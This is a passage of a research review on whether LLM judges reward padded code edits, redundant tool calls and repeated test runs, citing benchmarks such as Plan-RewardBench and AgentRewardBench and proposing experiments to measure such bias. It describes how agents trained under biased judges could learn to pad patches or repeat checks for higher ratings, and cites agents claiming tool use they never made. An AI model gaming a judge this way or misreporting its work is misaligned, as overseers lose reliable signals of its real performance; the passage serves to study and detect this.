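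*CodeScaler* (2026) shows how the same problem can arise in research on reward models. It compares the programs that its reward model for code scored highest in each group of attempts. The ones that failed were 28% longer than the ones that worked. Among the lowest-scored programs in each group, correct ones were half as long as incorrect ones. The model's developers infer that it partly relies on length, but harder problems could cause the same pattern because they need longer programs and produce more failures.

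### What developers want from an edit

Unlike these experiments, a study by Mittal and colleagues compared the choices of 13 judges with those of the developers who had requested the code. Each choice was between two model outputs, with about 500 pairs each for autocompletion, chat, and edits to code that the developer had highlighted. A language model noted how the outputs in each pair differed on qualities such as brevity, clarity and error handling. The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality influenced the developers' choices and each judge's.

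In the latest version of their paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Mittal and colleagues count eight qualities across the three settings that judges and developers weigh differently. The count varies between versions of the paper.

In chat, judges gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did. The difference was significant for four individual judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, even though the prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the decision. This resembles the length bias found in ratings of ordinary chat answers.

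For edits, by contrast, the judges gave too little weight to clarity, which the study describes as detailed documentation and explicit code. The study suggests that judges mainly check whether an edit makes the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers also want the code to become easier to read. In one example, the developer preferred the edit with more comments and less error handling, and the judge preferred the other. A judge can therefore undervalue added comments and overvalue added error handling in the same edit.

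No judge differed significantly from the developers in the weight it gave to brevity or error handling in edits. This is only weak evidence that judges have no length bias when rating edits. The samples were small, and even the best judge agreed with the developers on only 56% of edits, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two edits swapped places. The weights also come from comparing different edits, so they have the same weakness as the correlations in the Faros audit.

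### Judges that find fault with correct code

A judge that rejects code that is already correct could encourage longer edits even if it has no preference for length. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 small Python tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement.

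The models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to fix any program it rejected. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.6% to 34.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models also accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer prompts, though they had accepted few with the shortest.

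Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In about 48% the model claimed a logic error, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The researchers caught many of these mistakes by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If both passed the tests and behaved the same way, the fix was unnecessary and they counted the original as correct. In a new run with the longest prompt, this reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%.

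Such mistakes could make edits longer under step approval. Suppose the judge marks down the three-line bug fix because it doesn't handle a missing customer record, although the rest of the shop's code guarantees that the record exists. An agent that adds the unnecessary check next time will get a higher rating. Over many rounds of training, its edits could accumulate checks for problems that can't occur, even if the judge never prefers the longer of two equally good edits. The padding experiments wouldn't detect this effect, because they add material that no judge has marked an edit down for omitting.

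A rubric can contain the same kind of mistake. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the original bug. Many of those rejections may have been right, since a patch can pass such a test and still be incomplete. In five cases, however, the judge claimed that the patch would not compile, although it had already run successfully. The rubric wrongly required an updated header file and new dependencies, so an agent trained on it would have a reason to add both.

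### Why the padding experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the judge sees | What the researchers add | What the judge returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | A whole program | One unused function | Correct or incorrect | No consistent direction |
| Moon and colleagues | A whole program | Eight unused functions | Correct or incorrect | More programs accepted, right and wrong |
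| Zhao and colleagues | Two whole solutions | A note calling one of them long | The better solution | Fewer choices of the solution called long |
| Faros AI | A failed patch | Comments | A rubric score | No measurable change |
| Faros AI | A failed patch | Logging, error handling and comments | A rubric score | A drop of 0.03 to 0.07 |

The amount of padding can't explain the disagreement by itself. As padding increased, Gemini 2.0 Flash generally became more lenient in Moon and colleagues' tests, while the Faros judge became harsher in the company's own.

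The instructions are a more likely explanation. Instructions to judge only whether a program is correct give no grounds for penalising an unused function, so nothing offsets any bias towards length. The Faros rubrics include items on scope, which padding violates. Most of the drop came from those items, so it would probably have been much smaller without them. It is unknown whether the scores would then have risen.

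Ratings probably also depend on whether the judge sees a diff or a whole program. A diff marks each added line as a change, which can prompt the judge to consider why the agent made it. In a whole program, the judge can't tell whether an unused function was there before. Reviewers normally look at diffs, so the Faros experiment is closer to how a judge would rate an agent's edit.

Newer judges may also treat length differently. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on shorter and wordier versions of correct mathematics answers. An older model preferred the wordier versions, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and penalise them. This fits the contrast between Moon and colleagues' results with older judges and those of the more recent Faros audit, but Faros AI does not name its two judge models, and the paper tested mathematics answers rather than code edits.

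The coarse scale of pointwise rating can also hide an effect. Jiang and colleagues had ten models score solutions from 1 to 5, one at a time. Individual models gave the correct and the incorrect solution the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs.

None of the padding experiments asked judges for a single overall quality score, although step approval could naturally take that form. To give such a score, a judge must weigh tidiness against thoroughness, and neither a correctness verdict nor a rubric with scope items shows how it would do that. *Beyond Passing Tests* warns that length bias could distort judges' readability scores in particular.

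### An experiment that could settle the question

A factorial experiment, which varies several factors and tries every combination of them, could separate these explanations. It could start with 100 working patches and 100 failed ones from real software projects. Researchers would make six enlarged versions of each patch:

- one with extra comments
- one with unused functions
- one with logging and error handling
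- one with useful new tests
- one with new tests that only duplicate existing ones
- one rewritten throughout in a more thorough style, with the same behaviour

The rewritten version would test the Faros explanation.

The enlarged patches should be realistic in size. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compared patches from 28 systems that fix reported problems in real software with the developers' own fixes. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed about 122% more. One set of enlarged patches could therefore be about 120% longer than the originals, and another 50% longer. Moon and colleagues' largest programs were six times the original length, far beyond that range.

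Each judge would rate every patch both as a diff and as part of the whole file, under three sets of instructions that ask for a correctness verdict, an overall quality score and a rubric score with scope items. One judge should be Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that the results can be compared with the earlier ones, and another should be a current model. That makes 28,800 ratings of enlarged patches and 2,400 of the originals, which is manageable for an automated judge. Repeating some of the ratings would show how much the scores vary by chance.

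If the disagreement comes from the instructions, the same judge should rate an enlarged patch higher when asked whether it is correct and lower when given the rubric. If it comes from the age of the judge model, the older model should favour the enlarged patches and the newer one should not, whatever the instructions. Ratings of the working patches would show whether padding raises the rating of an agent's patch when the agent has already solved the task.

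The judges might also mark down padding because it looks artificial. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark about demonstrating bugs, includes a way to check this. Its developers asked GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to distinguish patches with deliberately inserted bugs from real historical ones of similar size. To check that the models could spot an obvious fake, they added needless helper functions, wrappers or unnatural comments to 100 of the patches. The padding experiment could ask its judges the same question and separately analyse the patches they could not identify as altered.

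The tests need separate treatment because a good test makes an edit both longer and better. Researchers can identify useful tests by running them on deliberately broken versions of the code. A new test is useful if it catches a fault that the existing tests miss, and a duplicate catches nothing new. With useful and duplicate tests of equal length, the changes in rating would be roughly

change from useful tests = credit for usefulness + effect of size,

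change from duplicate tests = effect of size.

If adding useful tests raised the score by 0.10 and adding duplicate tests raised it by 0.07, most of the increase from useful tests would come from the added length. Without length bias, duplicate tests would leave the score unchanged or lower it slightly.

Judges may find this distinction difficult. Jiang and colleagues asked judges which of two tests had the right expected output. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79.5% correct, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.2%, barely better than guessing. A judge that can't tell a correct test from an incorrect one is unlikely to recognise a duplicate, so it may reward an agent for adding tests of any kind.

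## Do extra tool calls and repeated checks raise the rating?

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of whether extra tool calls and repeated checks raise the rating. For code edits, researchers have padded finished programs and asked judges to rate them again. For tool calls, one researcher has designed such a test but reports no results. The main claim that judges reward needless calls comes from reading examples of judges' mistakes. There is better evidence on whether judges detect repetition when asked about it, and on how well they rate long trajectories.

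### Why a repeated check might get a high rating

A judge might rate the web shop agent's third test run as highly as its first for several reasons. It may be biased towards more calls, recognising the run as a repeat but still rating it highly because it treats checking as a sign of care. It may have missed the repetition and treated the run as a new check. Or it may read long inputs poorly. If the earlier test runs are buried under thousands of lines of output, all its ratings may be unreliable, including those of useful steps.

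These faults have different effects on an agent in training. If the judge prefers more calls, almost any extra call raises the agent's rating. If it misses repetition, only extra calls that look informative raise the rating, and labeling the repeats for the judge should solve the problem. If it reads long inputs poorly, its errors may raise or lower the rating of a longer trajectory. A benchmark that reports only how often judges choose the better trajectory doesn't show which of these faults caused the errors.

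### Effort bias in Plan-RewardBench

Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias" towards needless tool calls. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, consists of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools available, and the judge has to pick the better one. The researchers ran agents based on several models on each task. About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered runs, including any mistakes the agents made. The researchers altered the rest, for example by inserting a needless call or repeating a call that had failed.

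A panel of judge models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones. They kept a pair only if a separate comparison confirmed which trajectory was better. Two people also judged a sample of 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other, but the reported figures don't include how often these two people agreed with the panel.

The researchers also balanced the pairs for length and for the share of text that came from tools. Where no tool could help, the better trajectories averaged 1,363 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and the worse ones 1,358. For the hardest planning tasks, the averages were 6,523 for the better trajectories and 6,554 for the worse. Safety refusals were an exception, with averages of 1,219 for the better and 2,233 for the worse. Balancing stops a judge from scoring well just by picking the shorter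 trajectory. It also hides length bias, because a judge that always picked the longer one would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

The most relevant part of the benchmark has 275 pairs in which the available tools are irrelevant or the one the user needs is missing. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 75.6% of them, GPT-5 in 69.7% and Qwen-Plus in 63.7%. Six other judges scored between 57% and 61%. The top two may lead partly because the panel used closely related models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

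Wang and colleagues observed effort bias on these pairs but didn't count how often it happens. The accuracy figures don't measure it either, because the most common fault in the rejected trajectories is claiming to have used a tool without calling it. The median trajectory in this group has only two turns, apparently too few to include a tool call. In one published example, a parent asks whether storms will affect soccer practice, and the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. The rejected trajectory is worse because it asks which weather website the parent prefers, as if the agent could open it. Neither trajectory calls a tool, so a judge that gets this pair wrong has not shown a preference for more calls.

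The researchers make a similar observation about blind retries, in which an agent repeats a failed call without changing anything. They say judges tend to credit the attempt even when it can't work, but again they report no rate. Blind retries are the most common fault in the rejected trajectories of the error-recovery group, yet ten of the 12 general-purpose judges chose correctly in 66% to 75% of that group's pairs. A strong preference for retries would probably have produced lower scores. However, the grading instructions name blind retries as a fault, and a judge without that instruction might be more generous.

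Redundant calls are also among the main faults in the planning group. The instructions for that group define a call as redundant if an earlier successful call already returned the information, unless the user has asked for an update. One or two such calls lower an otherwise perfect score from 5 to 4. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83.9% of the easy single-request pairs but only 45.8% of the hard pairs with several requests. With 73 hard pairs, the second result is indistinguishable from guessing. Many rejected planning trajectories also left part of the task undone, so these figures don't isolate the effect of redundancy either.

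### A padding test with no results for agents

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes the closest thing to a direct test. It starts with a good trajectory and appends redundant, repeated steps to a copy of it. A judge then compares the two, once in each order. The measure is

trajectory-length bias = verdicts for the padded trajectory / all verdicts on such pairs.

In the web shop, the original trajectory would stop after one successful test run, and the padded copy would run the same tests again. The task, tools and useful work would be identical, so a judge would have no good reason to prefer the copy.

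KC defines this measure for trajectories but reports numbers only for text, where the padding is repeated sentences. The only judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model compressed to run on a laptop. Out of 40 verdicts in each language, it preferred the padded text three times in English, seven times each in Arabic and Swahili, and ten times in Hindi.

Even those few verdicts may not reflect a preference for length. When the two texts swapped places, the judge gave the same verdict only 48% of the time in Swahili and 67% in Hindi, so some of its votes for padding were probably noise. In English, it chose the padded text only 7.5% of the time, compared with an error rate of 18.5% across all the types of damage tested, including deleted sentences and altered numbers, so repetition seems to have been relatively easy for it to reject. This fits the earlier finding that pasting a chat answer three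 times lowered the answer's win rate. However, a repeated test run is harder to dismiss than a repeated sentence because it resembles a sensible precaution.

The measure would also need a small change before anyone used it to decide whether a judge is safe to train on. KC's overall reliability score subtracts for length only when the padded version wins more than half of all verdicts, with ties counted in the total. A judge that chose the padded trajectory 40% of the time, chose the original 20% of the time and called a tie in the other 40% would receive no penalty, even though an agent would gain from padding. Comparing the padded version's wins with its losses would fix this.

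### Whether judges notice repetition

Web agents provide better evidence on whether judges notice repetition. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 trajectories from four agents that browse websites. The experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. Several judges answered the same questions. When they saw the agent's actions and a text version of the final page, their results on loops were:

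| Judge | Share of looping trajectories flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 79% |

The stronger judges could detect loops when asked. GPT-4o mini often missed them, and it missed more when given more of the final page. It flagged 59% of the loops when given only the agent's actions and reasoning, 46% when the page text was added, and 17% when a screenshot was added as well. The list of actions contained the evidence of looping every time, so the extra material seems to have made the model less likely to use it.

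These results don't show how a judge rates repetition when nobody asks about it. A loop such as clicking a disabled button over and over is also more obvious than a third test run. Lù and colleagues asked about success and loops as separate questions, and they don't report whether a judge that detected a loop was less likely to call the trajectory successful.

GPT-4o was much too strict about unnecessary actions with possible side effects. It flagged 92% of the trajectories that the experts had flagged, but only 8% of its flags were correct. A judge that misses waste in an overall rating could therefore become too harsh when asked about it explicitly.

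Smaller judges can also catch a repeated call if they have a procedure to check against. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules. He then changed one step of a correct trajectory and replayed the calls, so that every result still came from the simulation. In 50 trajectories, the changed step made the agent look up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A 14-billion-parameter model, told to check each step, flagged all 50 and none of 100 correct trajectories. However, the repeated lookup replaced a required call, so the judge may have flagged the failure to read the policy rather than the repetition.

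Judges need to be tested on correct trajectories too, because a judge can catch faults by flagging everything. An 8-billion-parameter model flagged 99% of the faulty trajectories but also every correct one. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the original trajectories from its flag rate on the altered copies, and for this model the difference was about zero. A padding test needs the same subtraction, since a judge that approves of nearly everything will also approve of most redundant checks.

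Software that prepares the trajectory can also affect what a judge detects. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that replaces repeated tool output with a short reference to the earlier copy. This might make a repeated test run easier to spot, and it stops the repeated output from making the trajectory look more substantial.

### Why judges miss successes in long trajectories

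If judges simply preferred more calls, they should be generous to long trajectories. The web-agent data show the opposite for successful ones. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of Lù and colleagues' trajectories that divided them into thirds by length. It calculated each judge's sensitivity, the share of truly successful trajectories that the judge called successful:

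| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER, an earlier judge design | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% |

This counts against a strong general preference for long trajectories, but it is not a clean test of length bias. The figures compare different trajectories on different tasks, and the longest third includes trajectories that hit the step limit. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they say it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. They have planned, but not run, an experiment that would show judges the same trajectory in different forms.

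One likely reason for the drop is that a longer trajectory gives the judge more to misread. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a serious fault in 3% of the steps of successful trajectories, independently at each step, and rejects a trajectory if it finds any. It would accept 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of successful trajectories with ten steps, but only 0.97⁴⁰, or 30%, of those with 40. Its sensitivity would fall steeply as trajectories got longer, even without any length bias.

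An extra tool call can lower a strict judge's rating by giving the judge another opportunity to find a violation. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example from a simulated customer-service benchmark. The written policy forbids agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the official score ignores this rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. As the judge, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of all successful conversations. It cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's conversations and in none of those for GPT-4o's. It rated GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead on retail tasks, although GPT-4o was actually 9 points behind.

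Long trajectories also fail more often. *WorldBench* (2026) found that success rates generally fell with length across the nine models it tested. Failures affect a judge's measured sensitivity only if the experts mislabel some of them as successes. Suppose the experts recognise every success but mislabel 5% of failures. If 50 of 100 short trajectories succeed, 2.5 failures join the 50 real successes, and a perfect judge's measured sensitivity is 95%. If only 10 of 100 long trajectories succeed, 4.5 failures join the 10 real successes, and the same judge's measured sensitivity is 69%. Lù and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.3% of the trajectories that two of them labelled, so some such errors are likely.

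Differences between agents could also look like an effect of length if some agents tend to take more steps than others. Li reanalysed Lù and colleagues' trajectories and found that all 15 evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed trajectories more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted Llama 3.3's less often.

Sensitivity also measures only how the judge rates successes. A judge that recognises 18% of long successes might reject nearly every long trajectory, or it might accept successes and failures at similar rates because it can't follow long trajectories. The share of long failures it accepts would distinguish the two, but Ameur and colleagues don't report it.

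Plan-RewardBench offers a fairer comparison because its pairs are balanced for length. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. However, the longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so the input can exceed 32,000 only when a judge reads two trajectories together, and few pairs can be that long. Accuracy changed less regularly with the number of turns. Judge models averaged 60% on trajectories with up to five turns, 72% with 16 to 20, and 66% with more than 30. This suggests that extra steps don't necessarily confuse a judge, though large amounts of text may.

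### Rating one call at a time

Step approval depends on ratings of single steps, but no published study seems to have tested how a judge that rates each step responds to padded or repeated tool calls. The experiment that lengthened steps in mathematical solutions used a similar method, but those steps made no tool calls. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) does cover tool use, with about 1,000 trajectories in which people labelled how effective each step was. Researchers could use it to check whether judges overrate ineffective calls, but those calls would differ from the effective ones in other ways too.

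The training method in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each tool call is necessary. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question without using that tool at some point. This should catch a search when the question didn't require one. But if the question did require a search, an identical third search also seems to meet the definition, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent has already learned.

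A clean test would have to keep the proposed call the same and change only whether it is useful, which could be done by reordering the earlier steps. In one version of the web shop trajectory, the agent tidies the code and then runs the tests, which pass. In the other, it runs the tests and then tidies the code. Both histories contain the same steps and are about equally long. In both versions, the agent then proposes to run the tests again. This run is redundant in the first version but useful in the second, where the code has changed since the last run.

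Several other things would have to stay fixed:

- The command and the agent's stated reason for running it should be identical, since a phrase such as "to be thorough" could affect the rating.
- The earlier results should come from actually running the code, as in Mohammadi's simulation.
- The tests should always give the same result on the same code, because repeating an unreliable test can be useful.
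- The instructions should state what a test run costs, or that it is free.

A count of calls can't replace this design, because, as *CARE-PO* (2026) points out, it doesn't distinguish repeated calls from productive ones.

The judge would rate the test run in both versions, and would also rate stopping in the version where nothing has changed. Afterwards, the researchers would ask it whether the redundant run could reveal anything new. Invented ratings show how the faults would differ:

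| Judge | Useful run | Redundant run | Stopping instead of the redundant run | Says the redundant run could reveal something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Prefers more calls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| Misses the repetition | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |

Under step approval, both faulty judges would train an agent to repeat the tests, because they rate the redundant run above stopping. Only the follow-up question distinguishes them. The researchers could test whether a judge reads long inputs poorly by inserting the same unrelated file listings into both histories. If an accurate judge's ratings of the useful and redundant runs moved closer together as the listings grew, input length would be the cause.

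## How much of the extra work is waste?

The best evidence on waste in code edits comes from Goel and colleagues, who checked whether each block of each patch was needed in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. The agents' patches were much larger than the developers', but on bug fixes most of the extra was tests and documentation, and the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'. The evidence on tool calls is weaker and suggests more waste.

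### Testing each block of a patch

The method has five steps:

1. Replay the agent's file edits on the original code, recording which step wrote each line. Discard the run if the result differs from the patch the agent submitted.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a stretch of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block.
3. Undo one block, leave the others in place, and run the task's tests again.
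4. Call the block needed if the tests now fail, and unneeded if they still pass. Repeat for every block.
5. Grade the developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way.

The result for a patch is its necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks.

In an example from Goel and colleagues, a function that reads dates crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, a debugging message, the fix itself, and a renamed variable. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but undoing any of the other three does not. One block out of four is needed, so the necessity precision is 0.25.

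Gaps in the tests make this method overstate waste, but the way it divides a patch into blocks can also hide some. In the web shop, the second agent put a comment above each line of the fix. Those comments are in the same block as the fix, so the method would count them as needed. A patch with only one block of code also scores 1 automatically, and half of the developers' patches had only one.

One of the two benchmarks restores the original test files before grading, so undoing an agent's test can't change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore base their main comparison on code blocks alone and call the score "code necessity".

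### Bug fixes

Most of the runs (6,728) come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems reported in Python projects. Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer. For blocks of code alone, the ratio was 0.86, so it changed less code than the developer did. With test files included, the ratio was 2.33, but that figure compares the agent's whole patch with only the developer's source code, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately.

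Goel and colleagues use "extra edits" for the unneeded blocks plus all the test edits they couldn't grade. The mix was very different on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages that mostly ask for new features:

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Comments, formatting and other | 5% | 4% |

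On SWE-bench Verified, code necessity averaged 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

In an average agent patch, about 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. That average gives a one-block patch as much weight as a ten-block patch. If all the blocks are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'. The agents' pooled figure is higher than their per-patch average because the unneeded blocks are concentrated in patches with many blocks, where a length bias would also matter most.

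Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks were left over from debugging steps, in which the agent was exploring or testing an idea. The agents wrote most of the rest as part of the fix, so it would look like part of the solution to a judge rating the edit.

A block's size was a poor clue to whether it belonged in the patch. Goel and colleagues looked for blocks outside every function the developer had changed. Given one such block and one other block, choosing by the "unneeded" label would identify the outside block about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing the larger block would succeed 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A judge that marked down every large block would therefore be about as unreliable as one that rewarded them.

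### What the unneeded code does

To find out what the unneeded blocks do, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they could check this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error or suppressing one.

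In 35% of the checked blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had added something the developer also wanted but the tests did not cover. In 45%, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had made a change the developer had not. About 11% made no difference that the scripts could detect, and the rest gave mixed results or matched neither version.

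These results allow a stricter comparison that also counts a block as needed if the developer's patch changes the program's behaviour in the same way. Code necessity then rises to 0.925 for agents and 0.970 for developers, so agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

The stricter check strongly favours developers, though, because it uses their own patches as the standard, so any developer block that changes behaviour matches by definition. When Goel and colleagues instead counted every change in behaviour as needed, the agents scored slightly higher than the developers, 0.978 to 0.970. So the ranking depends on whether you count behaviour that the developer left out as waste.

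Some of the extra work is surely waste, and some may be harmful, like the catch-all error block in the web shop. But a guard against bad input could be a sensible addition that the original developer didn't think of. Goel and colleagues have prepared a study in which people would label blocks as required or excessive, but they haven't run it. Until someone does, the 45% is best read as the share of unneeded code that a reviewer has to think about, because it affects what the program does and nobody clearly asked for it.

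### New features

On DeepSWE, code necessity was lower for both agents (0.797) and developers (0.785). Models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code; the correlation between solve rate and code necessity was −0.59 across 17 models. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68% of the tasks with a code necessity of 0.767, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 37% with 0.840. This relationship was almost absent on SWE-bench Verified.

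The correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved, so harder tasks don't seem to be the main reason. The stronger models may handle more situations than the tests check, including some that the task implied. They may also build more than the task asked for. The behaviour scripts covered only SWE-bench Verified, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

Either way, a judge that gave higher scores to patches with more untested code on tasks like these would often be favouring the models that solve more of the tasks. In a simple correlation, that would look like length bias even if the judge was responding to something other than length.

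### Are the added tests worth having?

Most of the extra work on bug fixes is tests, so whether it is waste depends largely on how useful those tests are. Goel and colleagues measured this by inserting 1,962 small bugs into the agents' patched code, across 271 tasks, and counting how many each set of tests caught. The agents' added tests caught 68%, the existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's own tests for the task caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total.

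A judge can therefore be right to rate a patch higher because it includes tests. But the experiment measured each patch's added tests as a group, so it doesn't show how many of them were necessary. If two of the web shop agent's five tests catch every bug that all five catch, the other three are padding, and the experiment would give the same result with or without them.

Some tests also cover code that nobody needed. Among patches that contained both added tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names found only in the unneeded code. These tests make the unneeded code harder to remove later, because deleting it breaks them.

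More tests don't necessarily cover more of the program. Milanese (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) in Java projects. Developers who used agents added tests more often than those who didn't. But in the 95 projects Milanese could build and run, the tests covered about the same share of the changed code in both groups. This is only a hint that some of the added tests are redundant, because two tests can run the same lines and check different things.

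Tests can also help the agent while it works, but *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of a large benefit on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 84% of its attempts and solved 74.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

The researchers then changed the instructions and reran four models. When asked to write test files, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 tasks, as many as before, and used 9% more input tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer tasks than before. When asked not to write any test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, given the same instruction, solved 291 instead of 300 and used 33% fewer. None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant,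 but for Kimi the data are compatible with a real loss of up to six percentage points.

If Kimi's loss of 13 tasks was real, writing tests helped but used a lot of tokens. Kimi used about 164 million more input tokens across the 500 tasks when it could write tests, or roughly 12.6 million for each additional task solved.

Many of these files were not tests in the usual sense. For all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered statements that check one. Printing values helps the agent understand the program now, but it won't detect future bugs. A judge that assumes a file offers lasting protection because its name contains "test" would overrate it.

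### Removing what isn't needed

Goel and colleagues also tried to remove the unneeded code from finished patches without using the benchmark's tests for the task, which a developer wouldn't have. In one method, a program undid each code block and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. In the other, a self-audit, the model saw its own diff and had to justify each block or drop it. They judged both methods by the stricter check:

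| Method | Share of unneeded code it removed | Share of removed code that was unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |

The two methods covered different sets of patches because only 2,495 patches had agent-written tests that the program could rerun reliably. On 2,344 patches where both methods could be used, removing only the blocks that both rejected was about as precise as the self-audit but found even less of the unneeded code (27%).

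More than half of what the program could remove without breaking a test was needed after all, mostly because no available test exercised it. A judge with access to test results should therefore not treat passing tests as proof that the removed material was padding.

The self-audit is the closest thing here to a judge reading a diff. Models dropped 41% of the unneeded blocks that added behaviour missing from the developer's patch, but only 15% of those that matched the developer's intent. They could partly tell the two kinds apart, but still kept most of the unneeded blocks. A separate judge might be stricter than a model reviewing its own work, but the study didn't test that.

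Stopping earlier would have removed little code. When Goel and colleagues cut runs off when the agent's own tests first passed, code necessity rose only from 0.700 to 0.710. Among runs that had continued and still solved the task, the later edits touched only tests, documentation or settings in half, and cancelled out in 43%, so they did not change the final patch. Some of the cancelled edits may have been useful experiments, but a judge rating each step separately could have approved them all.

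### Tool calls

Tool calls have no equivalent of undoing a block and rerunning the tests, so *CARE-PO* relies on a language model's judgment. It collected 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the agent could have skipped each call or merged it with a neighbouring one. It labelled 68% of all calls removable, and 83% of the runs contained at least one such call.

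The paper sorts the redundancy into three forms. Among the 183 runs with removable calls:

| Form | Share of runs | Share of those runs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that found nothing new | 91% | 42% |
| Calls that closely repeated an earlier one | 63% | 68% |
| Searches made while ignoring a useful clue | 42% | 74% |

Repeats probably don't cause most of these wrong answers. A stuck agent is likely both to repeat itself and to fail. But the pattern is still a good reason for a judge to treat an exact repeat as a warning sign. A judge that took it for diligence would often reward an agent for being stuck.

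The 68% should be treated with some caution because a language model judge supplied the labels, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. It does compare them with a fixed rule that flags calls with nearly the same arguments and results as an earlier call. In a later batch of 7,964 calls, the rule flagged 1,307, and the judge labeled almost all of those removable. This agreement supports the judge's labels in obvious cases but is little evidence of their accuracy in less obvious ones, such as whether a second source was worth consulting.

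Hindsight also inflates the figure. The first test run in the web shop counts as removable because it passed, and deleting it from the record would leave the same correct fix. But with the invented numbers used earlier, the run was worth almost three times its cost when the agent made it. The paper's first form also includes confirming a fact again after the agent has enough information, which is not always wasteful.

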